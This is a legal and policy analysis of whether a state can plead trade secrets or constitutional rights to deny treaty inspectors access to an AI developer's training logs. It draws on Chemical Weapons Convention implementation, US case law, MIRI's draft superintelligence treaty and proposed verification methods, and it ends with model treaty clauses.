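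On that view, sites that the federal government owns and runs are easy to open to inspectors, because the government has no constitutional rights against itself. Companies with government contracts or licences are a little harder. The government can make consent to inspections a condition of the contract or licence, but the condition has to relate to what the contract or licence is for. One appeals court held that a city could not demand a developer's geothermal wells in return for selling it land, because the wells were unrelated to the sale.

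For other private plants, Stockton relied on an exception for "pervasively regulated" industries, such as gun dealing and mining, whose owners expect inspections. The Supreme Court had set three conditions for this exception in 1987, in a case about a car scrapyard. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by notifying owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what inspectors may search. The draft Convention of August 1991 did not specify the frequency of routine inspections, so the study recommended adding a timetable.

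Even this exception does not normally let officials enter by force. If the owner refuses entry, they may still have to get a warrant from a judge. The study therefore proposed a simple warrant for routine inspections, which a judge would issue on proof that the plant was on the official list of declared sites.

### Why a judge's refusal could put the country in breach

Challenge inspections fit the exception badly, because owners cannot predict them and American courts protect privacy most strongly when officials suspect someone of wrongdoing. The government could seek a warrant, but a judge could refuse it. The draft treaty gave the United States no right to turn inspectors away from plants it had declared, so a judge's refusal could have put the country in breach.

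Stockton saw two solutions. Congress could regulate declared plants closely and say openly that it meant to "stretch the limits of the Fourth Amendment". Or negotiators could change the treaty so that a state could refuse an inspection that conflicted with its legal obligations, as the American position already allowed at undeclared sites. Paragraph 41 of the final treaty's Verification Annex is narrower and mentions only constitutional obligations.

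The same difficulty could arise over F. Suppose A's ministry asks a judge for a warrant on Monday. The accusing state has satellite images of F's cooling equipment and a report from an informant inside the company, but it will not show A the report for fear of exposing the informant. The judge decides that cooling equipment proves very little and refuses the warrant, perhaps correctly under A's law. If A promised access within 24 hours without exception, it is in breach on Tuesday. The study warned that requiring probable cause (a fair probability of finding evidence of a violation) could force other governments to reveal intelligence sources.

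### Injunctions and lost secrets

A company that expects an inspection may ask a court to block it. Stockton recommended that Congress ban injunctions against inspections and let companies claim compensation afterwards. One precedent is a federal statute that stops taxpayers from going to court to block the collection of most taxes, so they usually have to pay and then sue for a refund. Another is a 1944 Supreme Court decision that accepted limits on injunctions against wartime price controls.

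A court might well strike down the whole scheme if a company could neither stop an unlawful search nor recover its losses. The federal government is normally immune from suits for damages unless it consents, and the statute that gives its general consent has exceptions that would have defeated many inspection claims. The study therefore recommended that Congress waive immunity specifically for arms control inspections, on the grounds that the government should bear the cost of a treaty that protects national security.

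For trade secrets, the study used the federal pesticide statute as its model. Under that statute, companies mark the secrets in the data they submit, the agency restricts who sees them, and binding arbitration can set what another company must pay for relying on certain data. The study suggested a similarly simple procedure for secrets lost through inspections.

If A had adopted this advice, the judge would have had no power to grant F the two-week injunction. F could have sued A for its losses, but the inspectors would have kept working in the meantime. In some countries, though, the constitution guarantees a judge's protection before a search, and a statute could not remove that protection.

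### What Congress enacted in 1998

The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, four days before it entered into force. Congress did not pass a law to carry it out, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), until October 1998. In July 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration was still only proposing detailed rules on samples, records and inspections in its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The country therefore had duties under the treaty for more than two years without a complete set of domestic rules for performing them.

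The Act's warrant provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, require officials first to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement covers eight points, such as the purpose of the inspection and the plant's duty to report its chemicals. The company normally has no right to take part in the hearing. The judge therefore has little room to refuse, and the procedure is close to the simple warrant that the 1992 study proposed.

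For a challenge inspection without consent, the Act requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, and any other evidence that someone has violated the Act. It is unlawful to wilfully refuse or obstruct an authorised inspection.

Congress also rejected the advice about contracts. The U.S. Code prohibits making a federal contract or benefit conditional on waiving a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes. Congress did not ban injunctions either, and it let anyone subject to a search challenge the Act's constitutionality in court.

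It gave companies a stronger remedy for lost secrets. A company can claim compensation if an inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information, and the government cannot plead immunity. Once the company produces enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. But the company must give a year's notice before suing, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If F had this remedy, a rival could still be using its training method long before F received any compensation.

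The Act also punishes leaks. If the United States has to pay because of an inspector's conduct, it must impose sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years, including an asset freeze. Foreign companies that knowingly encouraged the leak face the same sanctions. This partly answers Carnahan's worry that an inspector who could earn enough from industrial espionage would hardly care about losing a job.

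The Act keeps inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data "unless required by the Convention". That exception is worth copying in an AI statute because it prevents the domestic limit from narrowing the treaty duty. Without it, a statute that protected "research data" could put F's training logs out of inspectors' reach.

### Are the American limits compatible with the treaty?

Critics have objected most to two other provisions. One lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The other bars samples collected in the country from being sent to a laboratory abroad. Before the Act passed, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that other countries would copy such exemptions to refuse inspections requested by the United States or to stop inspectors from having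 samples analysed abroad.

The president's power to deny an inspection request is very hard to reconcile with the Convention, because managed access does not include a general right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Convention already guards against abusive requests by letting the OPCW's executive council stop an inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. Defenders can fairly reply that the provision is not itself a breach, because the Act says the president "may" deny a request, which leaves every president free to comply. But if a president used the power, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would bar the United States from citing the Act to justify the refusal.

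The rule against sending samples abroad is harder to judge. The Verification Annex lets inspectors send samples off-site to laboratories designated by the OPCW, at least two of which must do the analysis. Defenders of the rule can point out that the OPCW has designated American laboratories, which could do this work without a sample leaving the country. But this works only while enough American laboratories hold the designation, and the accusing state may not trust results from laboratories in the country it accuses. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on taking copies of F's logs abroad, which would do less harm if inspectors could analyse the logs in A with their own equipment.

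Defenders of the criminal warrant have a better argument, because they can rely on paragraph 41. But Congress may have required more than the Constitution does. According to the 1992 study, an administrative warrant, which needs less evidence, would be enough for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. If a judge refused a criminal warrant but could constitutionally have granted an administrative one, the obstacle would be Congress's choice, and paragraph 41 would not cover it.

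These conflicts have stayed largely theoretical because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, it attached 28 conditions, including the criminal warrant requirement and the rule on samples. Supporters could reasonably say that a treaty with some American exceptions was better than one without the United States.

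### Australia's inspection warrants

Australia acted earlier and more simply, passing its Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act in 1994, three years before the Convention entered into force. Companies need a permit to produce or use certain chemicals above set quantities, so the government knows where the plants are and the owners know the treaty applies to them. Inspectors can enter with the occupier's consent or under an inspection warrant from a magistrate.

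The Act separates inspection warrants from warrants to search for evidence of an offence. For an inspection warrant, the magistrate considers whether inspectors need access to do their work under the Act, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a crime has probably taken place. If A had a similar law, its ministry could show the judge the inspection request and the relevant clause of the AI agreement, and would not need the informant's report.

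Australia could do this more easily than the United States because its constitution has no equivalent of the Fourth Amendment. The constitution does require "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, so a company might still claim compensation for a lost secret.

Most countries seem closer to Australia's position. *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues, 1993) surveyed legal scholars in 18 countries outside the United States. In most of those countries, inspectors did not need a judge's warrant to enter commercial premises, though many countries required an administrative agency's approval. Only a few let courts stop an inspection because it might reveal a trade secret. The survey is more than thirty years old, and several of the countries have since changed their constitutions or privacy laws.

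### What could an AI company claim?

F's strongest claim under American law would probably be that the inspection was an unreasonable search. Since 1992 the Supreme Court has made the exception for pervasively regulated industries harder to use. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards), and it refused to add hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

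A government could argue that training very large AI models poses such a risk, and a treaty on such training would be good evidence that many states think so. But it would be unwise to make compliance depend on winning that argument. *Patel* also held that a business must normally have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, without being punished for refusing in the meantime. The Court added that police could guard a register until the hearing. A's officials could similarly seal F's logs on Monday morning and bring F before a judge that afternoon.

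F could also claim that an inspection takes its property without compensation. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Whether disclosing them was a taking depended largely on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. The statute guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After Congress changed the statute in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose the data it submitted, so doing so was not a taking. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could seek compensation but not an injunction.

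A statute that gives F notice before it trains a model therefore helps A considerably. If F starts a large training run knowing that inspectors may read the logs in confidence, it will struggle to argue that the reading is a taking. F would have a stronger claim if the logs predated the statute or if an inspector breached confidentiality.

The physical visit might give F another claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by requiring them to let union organisers onto it for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. But it said that governments may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. This is another reason to license large data centres before promising anyone access to them.

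F's weakest claim would be compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. Handing existing logs to an inspector in private is much less like speech than writing such a report. The claim would be stronger if the AI agreement required F to publish its opinion of how dangerous its models were.

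### xAI's case against California

The clearest test of these claims so far is a suit by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenging a California law known as AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, was too vague and compelled it to speak. The company asked the court to block enforcement permanently.

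A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the finding that xAI was "not likely to succeed on the merits of its Takings Clause claim" as pleaded. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own too abstractly for the court to tell whether they were. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. xAI came closest to succeeding on its speech claim, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

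xAI's competitors did not help its case. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without suing, which made it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without giving away secrets. The article thinks xAI has a better point about timing, because the law covers systems that developers released before California enacted it. That argument follows from *Monsanto*, where advance notice mattered so much.

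*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. That month the same court gave a mixed ruling on two California climate disclosure laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now the state cannot make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The number of chips F ran is also a fact about its own operations, but the ruling does not settle how courts would treat it.

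A government should not rely too heavily on the March order, which was a preliminary ruling. F could avoid xAI's mistake by describing particular secrets in a sealed court filing, and training logs reveal far more than a summary of datasets. But inspectors would have a duty to keep F's logs secret, whereas California makes companies publish to everyone, including rivals. Publication was decisive in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because the law took the manufacturers' secrets.

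### Secrecy law in China

A Chinese AI company would have less chance of stopping an inspection in court. Tanzman and colleagues reported in 1993 that China did not ordinarily require a warrant for administrative inspections and did not let its courts review ratified treaties. China's unfair competition law protects trade secrets against theft and breach of confidence, and since 2021 the criminal code has also punished people who illegally provide them to foreign organisations. A Chinese statute implementing an AI agreement would therefore need to explicitly permit disclosure to treaty inspectors, or the company's engineers might be afraid to answer questions.

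State secrets are the larger obstacle. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence, and giving such secrets to foreigners requires official clearance. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval, though it lets the authorities handle such requests under treaties. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign law enforcement agency. Before joining, China would need to decide which official could clear a company's logs for inspection, and how quickly. If officials classified the logs after a request arrived, Article 27 would bar China from using the classification to excuse a refusal.

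### Keeping a domestic limit lawfully

A state that cannot or will not change its law can try to limit its promise by making a reservation when it joins. A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of part of a treaty for the state making it. Under the Vienna Convention, the state must make it no later than when it consents to be bound. When A ratified the AI agreement, it could have reserved the right to require a judge's warrant, but it cannot do so on Monday after the inspectors have asked to visit F.

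Article 19 of the Vienna Convention rules out a reservation if the treaty prohibits it, if the treaty allows only certain other reservations, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If the AI agreement had no rule on reservations, A could probably reserve the right to require a warrant that a judge could issue within the deadline. A reservation admitting inspectors only if the company consents would almost certainly fail, because it would let the suspected company block its own inspection.

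Other states can object to a reservation, but a state that says nothing for a year normally counts as having accepted it. Reservations are also reciprocal. If State A insists on probable cause before it admits inspectors, a state that accepts the reservation can insist on the same when A wants to inspect a site on that state's territory.

Vague reservations draw objections from other parties. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it declared that nothing in the treaty required action prohibited by its Constitution as the United States interpreted it. Several European governments objected, some arguing that a party may not invoke its internal law to avoid a treaty. They could not tell from the text which duties the United States had accepted. A reservation that describes one procedure, such as a warrant, is much easier to defend.

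A state may also make an interpretive declaration, which explains how it understands a provision without changing it. However, a court may treat a statement with that label as a reservation. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights did so with a Swiss "interpretative declaration" about fair trials and found the reservation invalid, and Switzerland remained bound by the full obligation. If A declared that it "understands" access to exclude trade secrets when the agreement plainly includes them, it too could remain bound by the full obligation.

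The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its object and purpose. The Senate insisted that the US Constitution let it attach reservations anyway, but that claim concerns the division of power within the US government and does not change what the other parties agreed to. When the United States ratified, it attached its condition on samples to the Verification Annex, where compatible reservations are allowed. It could not reserve a general right to refuse challenge inspections in the same way, because the duty to accept them is in the articles.

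In an AI agreement between only two states, however, a state that changes the terms when it ratifies is in effect proposing a new bargain. The treaty does not bind either state until the other agrees to the change.

### Powers to have in place before joining

A state that promises inspections of private AI developers should have at least these powers when the agreement enters into force for it:

- Officials can enter data centres with treaty inspectors, by force if necessary, and can copy records that the company controls elsewhere.
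- They can order a company to preserve its logs, and seal them, as soon as a request arrives.
- A judge is available at all hours and can issue a warrant on the strength of the treaty request, without proof that a crime has probably occurred.
- Large developers must register or hold a licence, which tells them in advance what inspectors may see.
- Refusing an authorised inspection and destroying evidence are offences, with penalties that a very rich company would notice.
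- A named official can clear state secrets for inspection, and the law protects employees who cooperate.
- A company can recover its losses promptly if a secret leaks, but it cannot use that risk to hold up the inspection.

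## How would proposed AI agreements treat the plea, and what wording would settle it?

One of the most detailed draft AI agreements would leave State A almost no room to plead confidentiality. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until they know how to do it safely.

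The draft exists in two versions. The web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a research paper. Both would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. States would also have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. No government has negotiated either text, and the web version describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law".

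### A duty to prevent and a duty to open the gate

Under Article I of both versions, each party must prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV bars each party from permitting anyone in its jurisdiction to train above the limit. A could therefore breach the agreement through F's training run as well as through F's refusal. A can meet the duty to prohibit by passing a law, but it is less clear what the duty to prevent demands. A could cite *Bosnian Genocide*, in which the International Court of Justice treated a duty to prevent as a duty of effort. The other parties could answer that a duty to prevent "all such development" requires success.

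Article X is clearer. It imposes an obligation of result, requiring the country where the site is to grant access within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, whoever owns the site.

Neither version lets a state limit access because of its constitution, property rights or proprietary information. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but left out its clause on constitutional obligations and its detailed rules on managed access. If states adopted the text as it stands, a tribunal would be unlikely to treat those protections as implied. The paper's commentary mentions the American constitution's rule on taking private property, but as a way to carry out the agreement, because the government could take over chips and pay for them.

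Article VII, on monitoring how chips are used, comes closest to managed access. Under it, the agreement's technical body may treat facilities differently according to their sensitivity "as relevant to national security". The paper adds that sensitive sites might get more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. But the technical body decides this, not A, and F's commercial secrets are not a ground for different treatment.

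A would do better to look for gaps in the wording. Article X gives inspectors access to a "suspected site" but does not mention records. Parties must give inspectors records when they gather chips into declared facilities, and must report the code for permitted runs above a hundredth of the limit, but F never declared the run in dispute. A could therefore let the inspectors into the machine hall and argue that it had never promised them the logs. The other parties would reply that an inspection is pointless if the inspectors can only look at the outside of the machines. They would probably win, but adding "and relevant records" to Article X would avoid the dispute.

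A could also object to the inspectors themselves, because both A and the accusing state must approve the team. A might reject engineers because they have worked, or hope to work, for F's main competitor. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors but does not stop A from later rejecting someone on them. An AI agreement needs the same rule as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state object to names on the general list, but not after it has received notice of an inspection.

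The 24 hours may also be too long. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach the training limit in under three hours, so 50,000 would need less than six. While the inspectors wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but Article X does not require anyone to preserve the logs.

### Who would see F's secrets?

Both versions require the agreement's information office to take precautions to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The versions differ greatly on who then receives the information.

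| | Web version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who learns about a declared training run | The new agency; other parties only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| What inspectors may take away from a declared run | No specific rule, though the agency must guard against copying | No data or storage devices |
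| Who supplies auditors inside high-risk organisations | The new agency | The United States and China |

The paper places stricter limits on what leaves F's building but requires wider sharing of what reaches the technical body. That body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Suppose F declares a smaller, permitted run and A submits the training code, as Article IV requires. Both countries could expect to receive the code, and both have companies that compete with F. The final model is better protected, because under Article XIII parties do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A tribunal would probably apply that specific rule over the general duty to share, but the drafters should say which prevails.

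A therefore has a much better reason to dislike the paper's version than the web version. It still has no better excuse for refusing inspectors, because it would have accepted the sharing rule when it joined. But if A is the United States or China, it could block a challenge inspection in the council, so it would never need to mention F's secrets.

Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks, along with losses to industry and the end of America's technological lead, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Their commentary includes trade secrets, health records and banking data in what supervised, logged access should protect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the example of staff reading the data in person at the training site. The proposal therefore protects bank and trade secrets by controlling how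 inspectors read them, not by exempting them from inspection. Neither version offers F compensation or a hearing if an inspector leaks something.

Some critics would not accept any such bargain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in AI because of the power it could give a state. If they are right, F's training method is part of A's national strength as well as F's property. A promise of confidentiality from the inspectors would then do little to reassure A, because they were sent by the rival government A least wants to inform.

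### An engineer who talks

The draft also gives inspectors a way to learn about violations when they are refused entry. Both versions protect people who in good faith give credible information about a violation, and void any contract term that would stop them, including a non-disclosure agreement. Parties must also prevent retaliation, including lawsuits and prosecutions.

Suppose an engineer at F has read the logs and tells the agency that one run used 45,000 chips for three months. F sues her for breaking her contract. A would probably need a statute barring its judges from enforcing the contract against her. Without one, A would breach the treaty if a judge ordered her to pay damages. A would also breach the treaty if a prosecutor charged her under its trade-secret law for the same report.

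This makes the plea less useful in practice, because A cannot keep the size of a training run secret if anyone who knows it may report it. The protection covers only information about violations and serious dangers, so an engineer who also handed over F's recipe for mixing training data might fall outside it.

### How A's case would end under the draft

F's data centre is far above the size threshold, so inspectors should already be monitoring it before anyone asks for a challenge inspection. Under Article VII, parties accept continuous on-site checks of how much the chips are used. If the technical body decides it cannot be sufficiently sure what the chips are doing, they must be switched off.

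That rule may matter more to F than the 24-hour deadline. F can keep its logs closed, but it may lose the use of its chips. A cannot avoid that result by showing that F is stubborn or that A's courts are slow, because the rule depends on what the inspectors can establish, not on who is to blame. But the inspectors still wouldn't learn what F did last month, so the rule can only supplement access, not replace it.

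If A refuses access, another party can demand an explanation, which A must give within five days. The council then decides whether A has violated the agreement. It can require more monitoring, make A give up hardware or call for sanctions. Neither version sends the dispute to a court. Under the paper's version, the two governments on the council would have to agree, so whether A's plea succeeds might depend on relations between Washington and Beijing.

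The draft allows military action, as a last resort, against a data centre where there is credible evidence of work on superintelligence. Training above the limit is on the list of violations that can justify such action, but refusing a challenge inspection is not. Whether the clause is compatible with the United Nations Charter's restrictions on force is a separate question. Still, a government that pleads trade secrets would have to consider that its rivals might act on their own suspicions.

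### Proposals that need less from the company

Other proposals try to reduce the need for F's consent. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties and propose a new inspectorate. Its first layer of monitoring would use electricity data, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and information volunteered by companies, and its second would be on-site inspections. An unusual pattern in the data could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

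Much of that first layer comes from power companies and customs offices, which F does not control, so F's refusal would hide less. But an automatic trigger only gets inspectors to the site, and the proposal leaves the rules on access for later work. The proposal also identifies a staffing problem that affects secrecy. Inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical agencies earn roughly 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. An inspector who has just read F's training method could multiply their salary by joining F's competitor.

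*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and of companies' information security and internal governance. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. AI safety institutes are mostly government bodies, so F might find it easier to show its logs to the one in A than to a team from abroad. But other governments would then have to trust A's institute. Since the institute would be an organ of A, its failure to obtain the logs would also be A's failure.

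Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. An independent auditor could read the logs in place of foreign officials and tell them only whether F kept within the limit. The agreement would have to settle who pays the auditor, because an auditor paid by F would have a reason to be lenient.

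Existing bodies could not fill the gap. The chemical weapons inspectorate wants AI companies to cooperate with it, but it has no power to make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*. An AI inspectorate could not compel F either, unless A promised to use its own powers.

### Checking the logs without reading them

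Privacy-preserving computation is a set of techniques for answering a question about data without revealing the data. For example, both sides could check a simple program, of the kind that the chemical sampling rules suggest, before it reads F's logs. The program could run on a sealed computer inside F's building and print a single number, the size of the largest training run, while F checked that nothing else came out.

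The number would be unreliable if F fed the program false logs. To make this harder, F's computers could send the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the logs every hour. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals practically nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a single digit. The inspectors would then notice if F rewrote March's logs in June.

F might still have written false logs in March. Inspectors could test for this by choosing stretches of the training run at random and having a trusted computer repeat them to see if the results match. Suppose the logs describe 10,000 stretches and F has faked one in twenty. The inspectors would miss every fake about 8 per cent of the time if they repeated 50 stretches, and less than 1 per cent of the time if they repeated 100.

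The hardest problem is work that F never logged. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the time the chips were running. This would be extremely hard at MIRI's proposed limit, because F's 50,000 chips could complete a banned run in about 0.2 per cent of a four-month period. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the chips' time, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for about five banned runs. A higher limit would be much easier to check but would permit more powerful models.

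A more ambitious technique, the zero-knowledge proof, would let F prove mathematically that a statement about its training run is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have made such proofs work for small models, but producing one takes far more computing than the training itself, so they are impractical for a run like F's.

In two 2025 reports, researchers look for combinations of verification methods. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford's Martin School consider states that distrust each other and want to protect their secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If F's secrecy defeated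 one layer, the others might still work. But Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology has not yet been built or tested against determined attackers.

Scher and colleagues are also cautious about technology that would let inspectors work remotely. They cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state afraid of being caught would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress, and concluded that inspectors would need to be physically present or the chips would have to be off.

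Even imperfect versions of these techniques weaken A's legal position. A will struggle to plead necessity, or to claim that it made reasonable efforts, if it could have offered the sealed computer and did not. If the agreement lets A limit access on condition that it provides other means, A may be required to offer the sealed computer.

A could try to use this to its advantage by refusing to admit inspectors until engineers had perfected the program, which could take years. The agreement should therefore require ordinary access until the inspectorate has approved a substitute. Some simple substitutes already exist, such as letting two inspectors read the logs in a guarded room without phones or notebooks.

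### Four clauses for the same dispute

Much depends on the wording, as the following model clauses show. Suppose F refuses access on Monday morning. At four that afternoon, A's highest court forbids the ministry from letting foreign inspectors read F's logs without F's consent, because A's constitution protects trade secrets as property. The order does not cover the machine hall.

### Absolute access

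> Each party shall give inspectors access to any site or record within 24 hours of their request. Neither a party's internal law nor any private right shall justify delay or refusal.

A admits the inspectors to the hall but obeys the court and withholds the logs. It is in breach from nine on Tuesday until the inspectors can read them. The second sentence changes less than it seems to, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention already bars a state from using its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. It mostly stops A from arguing that "access" was implicitly subject to property rights. It would not release A from a treaty with a state outside the agreement.

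The clause most benefits the accusing state, along with governments whose courts cannot block them. It invites espionage because "any record" includes F's model weights and its customers' files, and a government could invent a suspicion to see them. Replacing "any record" with "any record relevant to the suspected violation" would help, although people would then argue about relevance. Countries with powerful constitutional courts might refuse to join or try to attach a reservation.

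### Constitutional limits, with a duty to offer alternatives

> Each party shall provide access to sites and relevant records within 24 hours. It may limit access only as far as a constitutional rule on property or searches requires, and only if it notified the other parties of that rule when it joined. It shall then provide, within the same 24 hours, other means by which inspectors can establish the facts with comparable confidence. Until inspectors can do so, it shall keep the chips concerned switched off.

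If A notified the others of its property rule, it can obey its court without breaking the agreement, but it must still show the size of F's run another way by Tuesday morning, such as with the sealed computer. If F cooperates, the inspectors learn the size of the run, F keeps its recipe secret and A has complied. If F refuses to run the program, A breaches the agreement by failing to provide an alternative, and it must also switch off the chips.

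This wording is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty of reasonable effort, because the alternative has to work. The notification rule also prevents A from relying on a constitutional amendment made after it joins.

Constitutional democracies and their companies would gain the most. A dishonest government could notify the others of a very broad rule, or its judges could interpret a narrow one too broadly. The government could also offer a rigged program and spend weeks defending it. The inspectorate, not the inspected state, should therefore decide whether the alternative gives comparable confidence.

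### Best efforts

> Each party shall use its best efforts, consistent with its laws, to secure access for inspectors within 24 hours.

If A's ministry asked for a warrant, argued the case and lost, A has probably complied with the agreement, even though the inspectors have not seen the logs.

This clause benefits F and governments that host large developers and don't want to confront them. Its most dangerous words are "consistent with its laws", which would let A pass a strict secrecy law next year and cite it the year after. Article 27 would not stop A, because A would be relying on the agreement's own exception. The other parties could accuse A of bad faith if it had obviously written the law to block inspections, but they would have to prove it.

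If negotiators cannot get anything stronger, they could still delete those four words and list the minimum steps a party must take: order the company to admit the inspectors, seal its logs, apply for a warrant the same day, and suspend its licence if it still refuses. A would then be in breach if it skipped a step, even if taking that step would not have got the inspectors in.

### Compensation and a confidentiality tribunal

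> Each party shall provide access to sites and relevant records within 24 hours, and no claim of confidentiality shall suspend that access. Until a confidentiality tribunal has ruled, inspectors shall read disputed records only on site and not copy them. The parties shall compensate a company for any loss caused by an inspector's misuse or disclosure of its secrets.

Under this clause, the inspectors should be reading F's logs in a guarded room on Tuesday morning while F's lawyers ask the tribunal to stop them from taking copies. A's court has forbidden the inspectors to read the logs, so A is in breach if it obeys the court. But the clause might have persuaded the court not to make the order, because judges are more likely to tolerate an intrusion on property if the owner has a fair hearing and a reliable source of compensation. If A's constitution required F's consent regardless of compensation,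 A would still be in breach.

Inspectors can work faster, and F gets a remedy that neither version of the MIRI draft would give it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a commission for confidentiality disputes between member states and the inspectorate, but a company cannot bring a claim there itself.

The clause gives F a reason to dispute every page and to blame inspectors whenever a rival catches up. The rival might have worked out the method independently, and it is hard to prove where an idea came from. The tribunal would need technical experts, short deadlines and the power to make a company pay for frivolous claims. It would also help if the state that nominated a leaking inspector paid first. If all the parties shared the bill equally, a government that gained a training method worth billions through its own inspector might think the method was worth more than its share of the bill.

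Negotiators could combine this clause with the one on constitutional limits. Inspectors would normally read the logs on site, and the tribunal and compensation would protect F. A state that had notified the others of a constitutional bar could use the sealed computer instead, if the inspectorate had tested and approved the computer before any dispute began. State A could then obey its court on Monday and still give the inspectors the size of F's run by nine on Tuesday.
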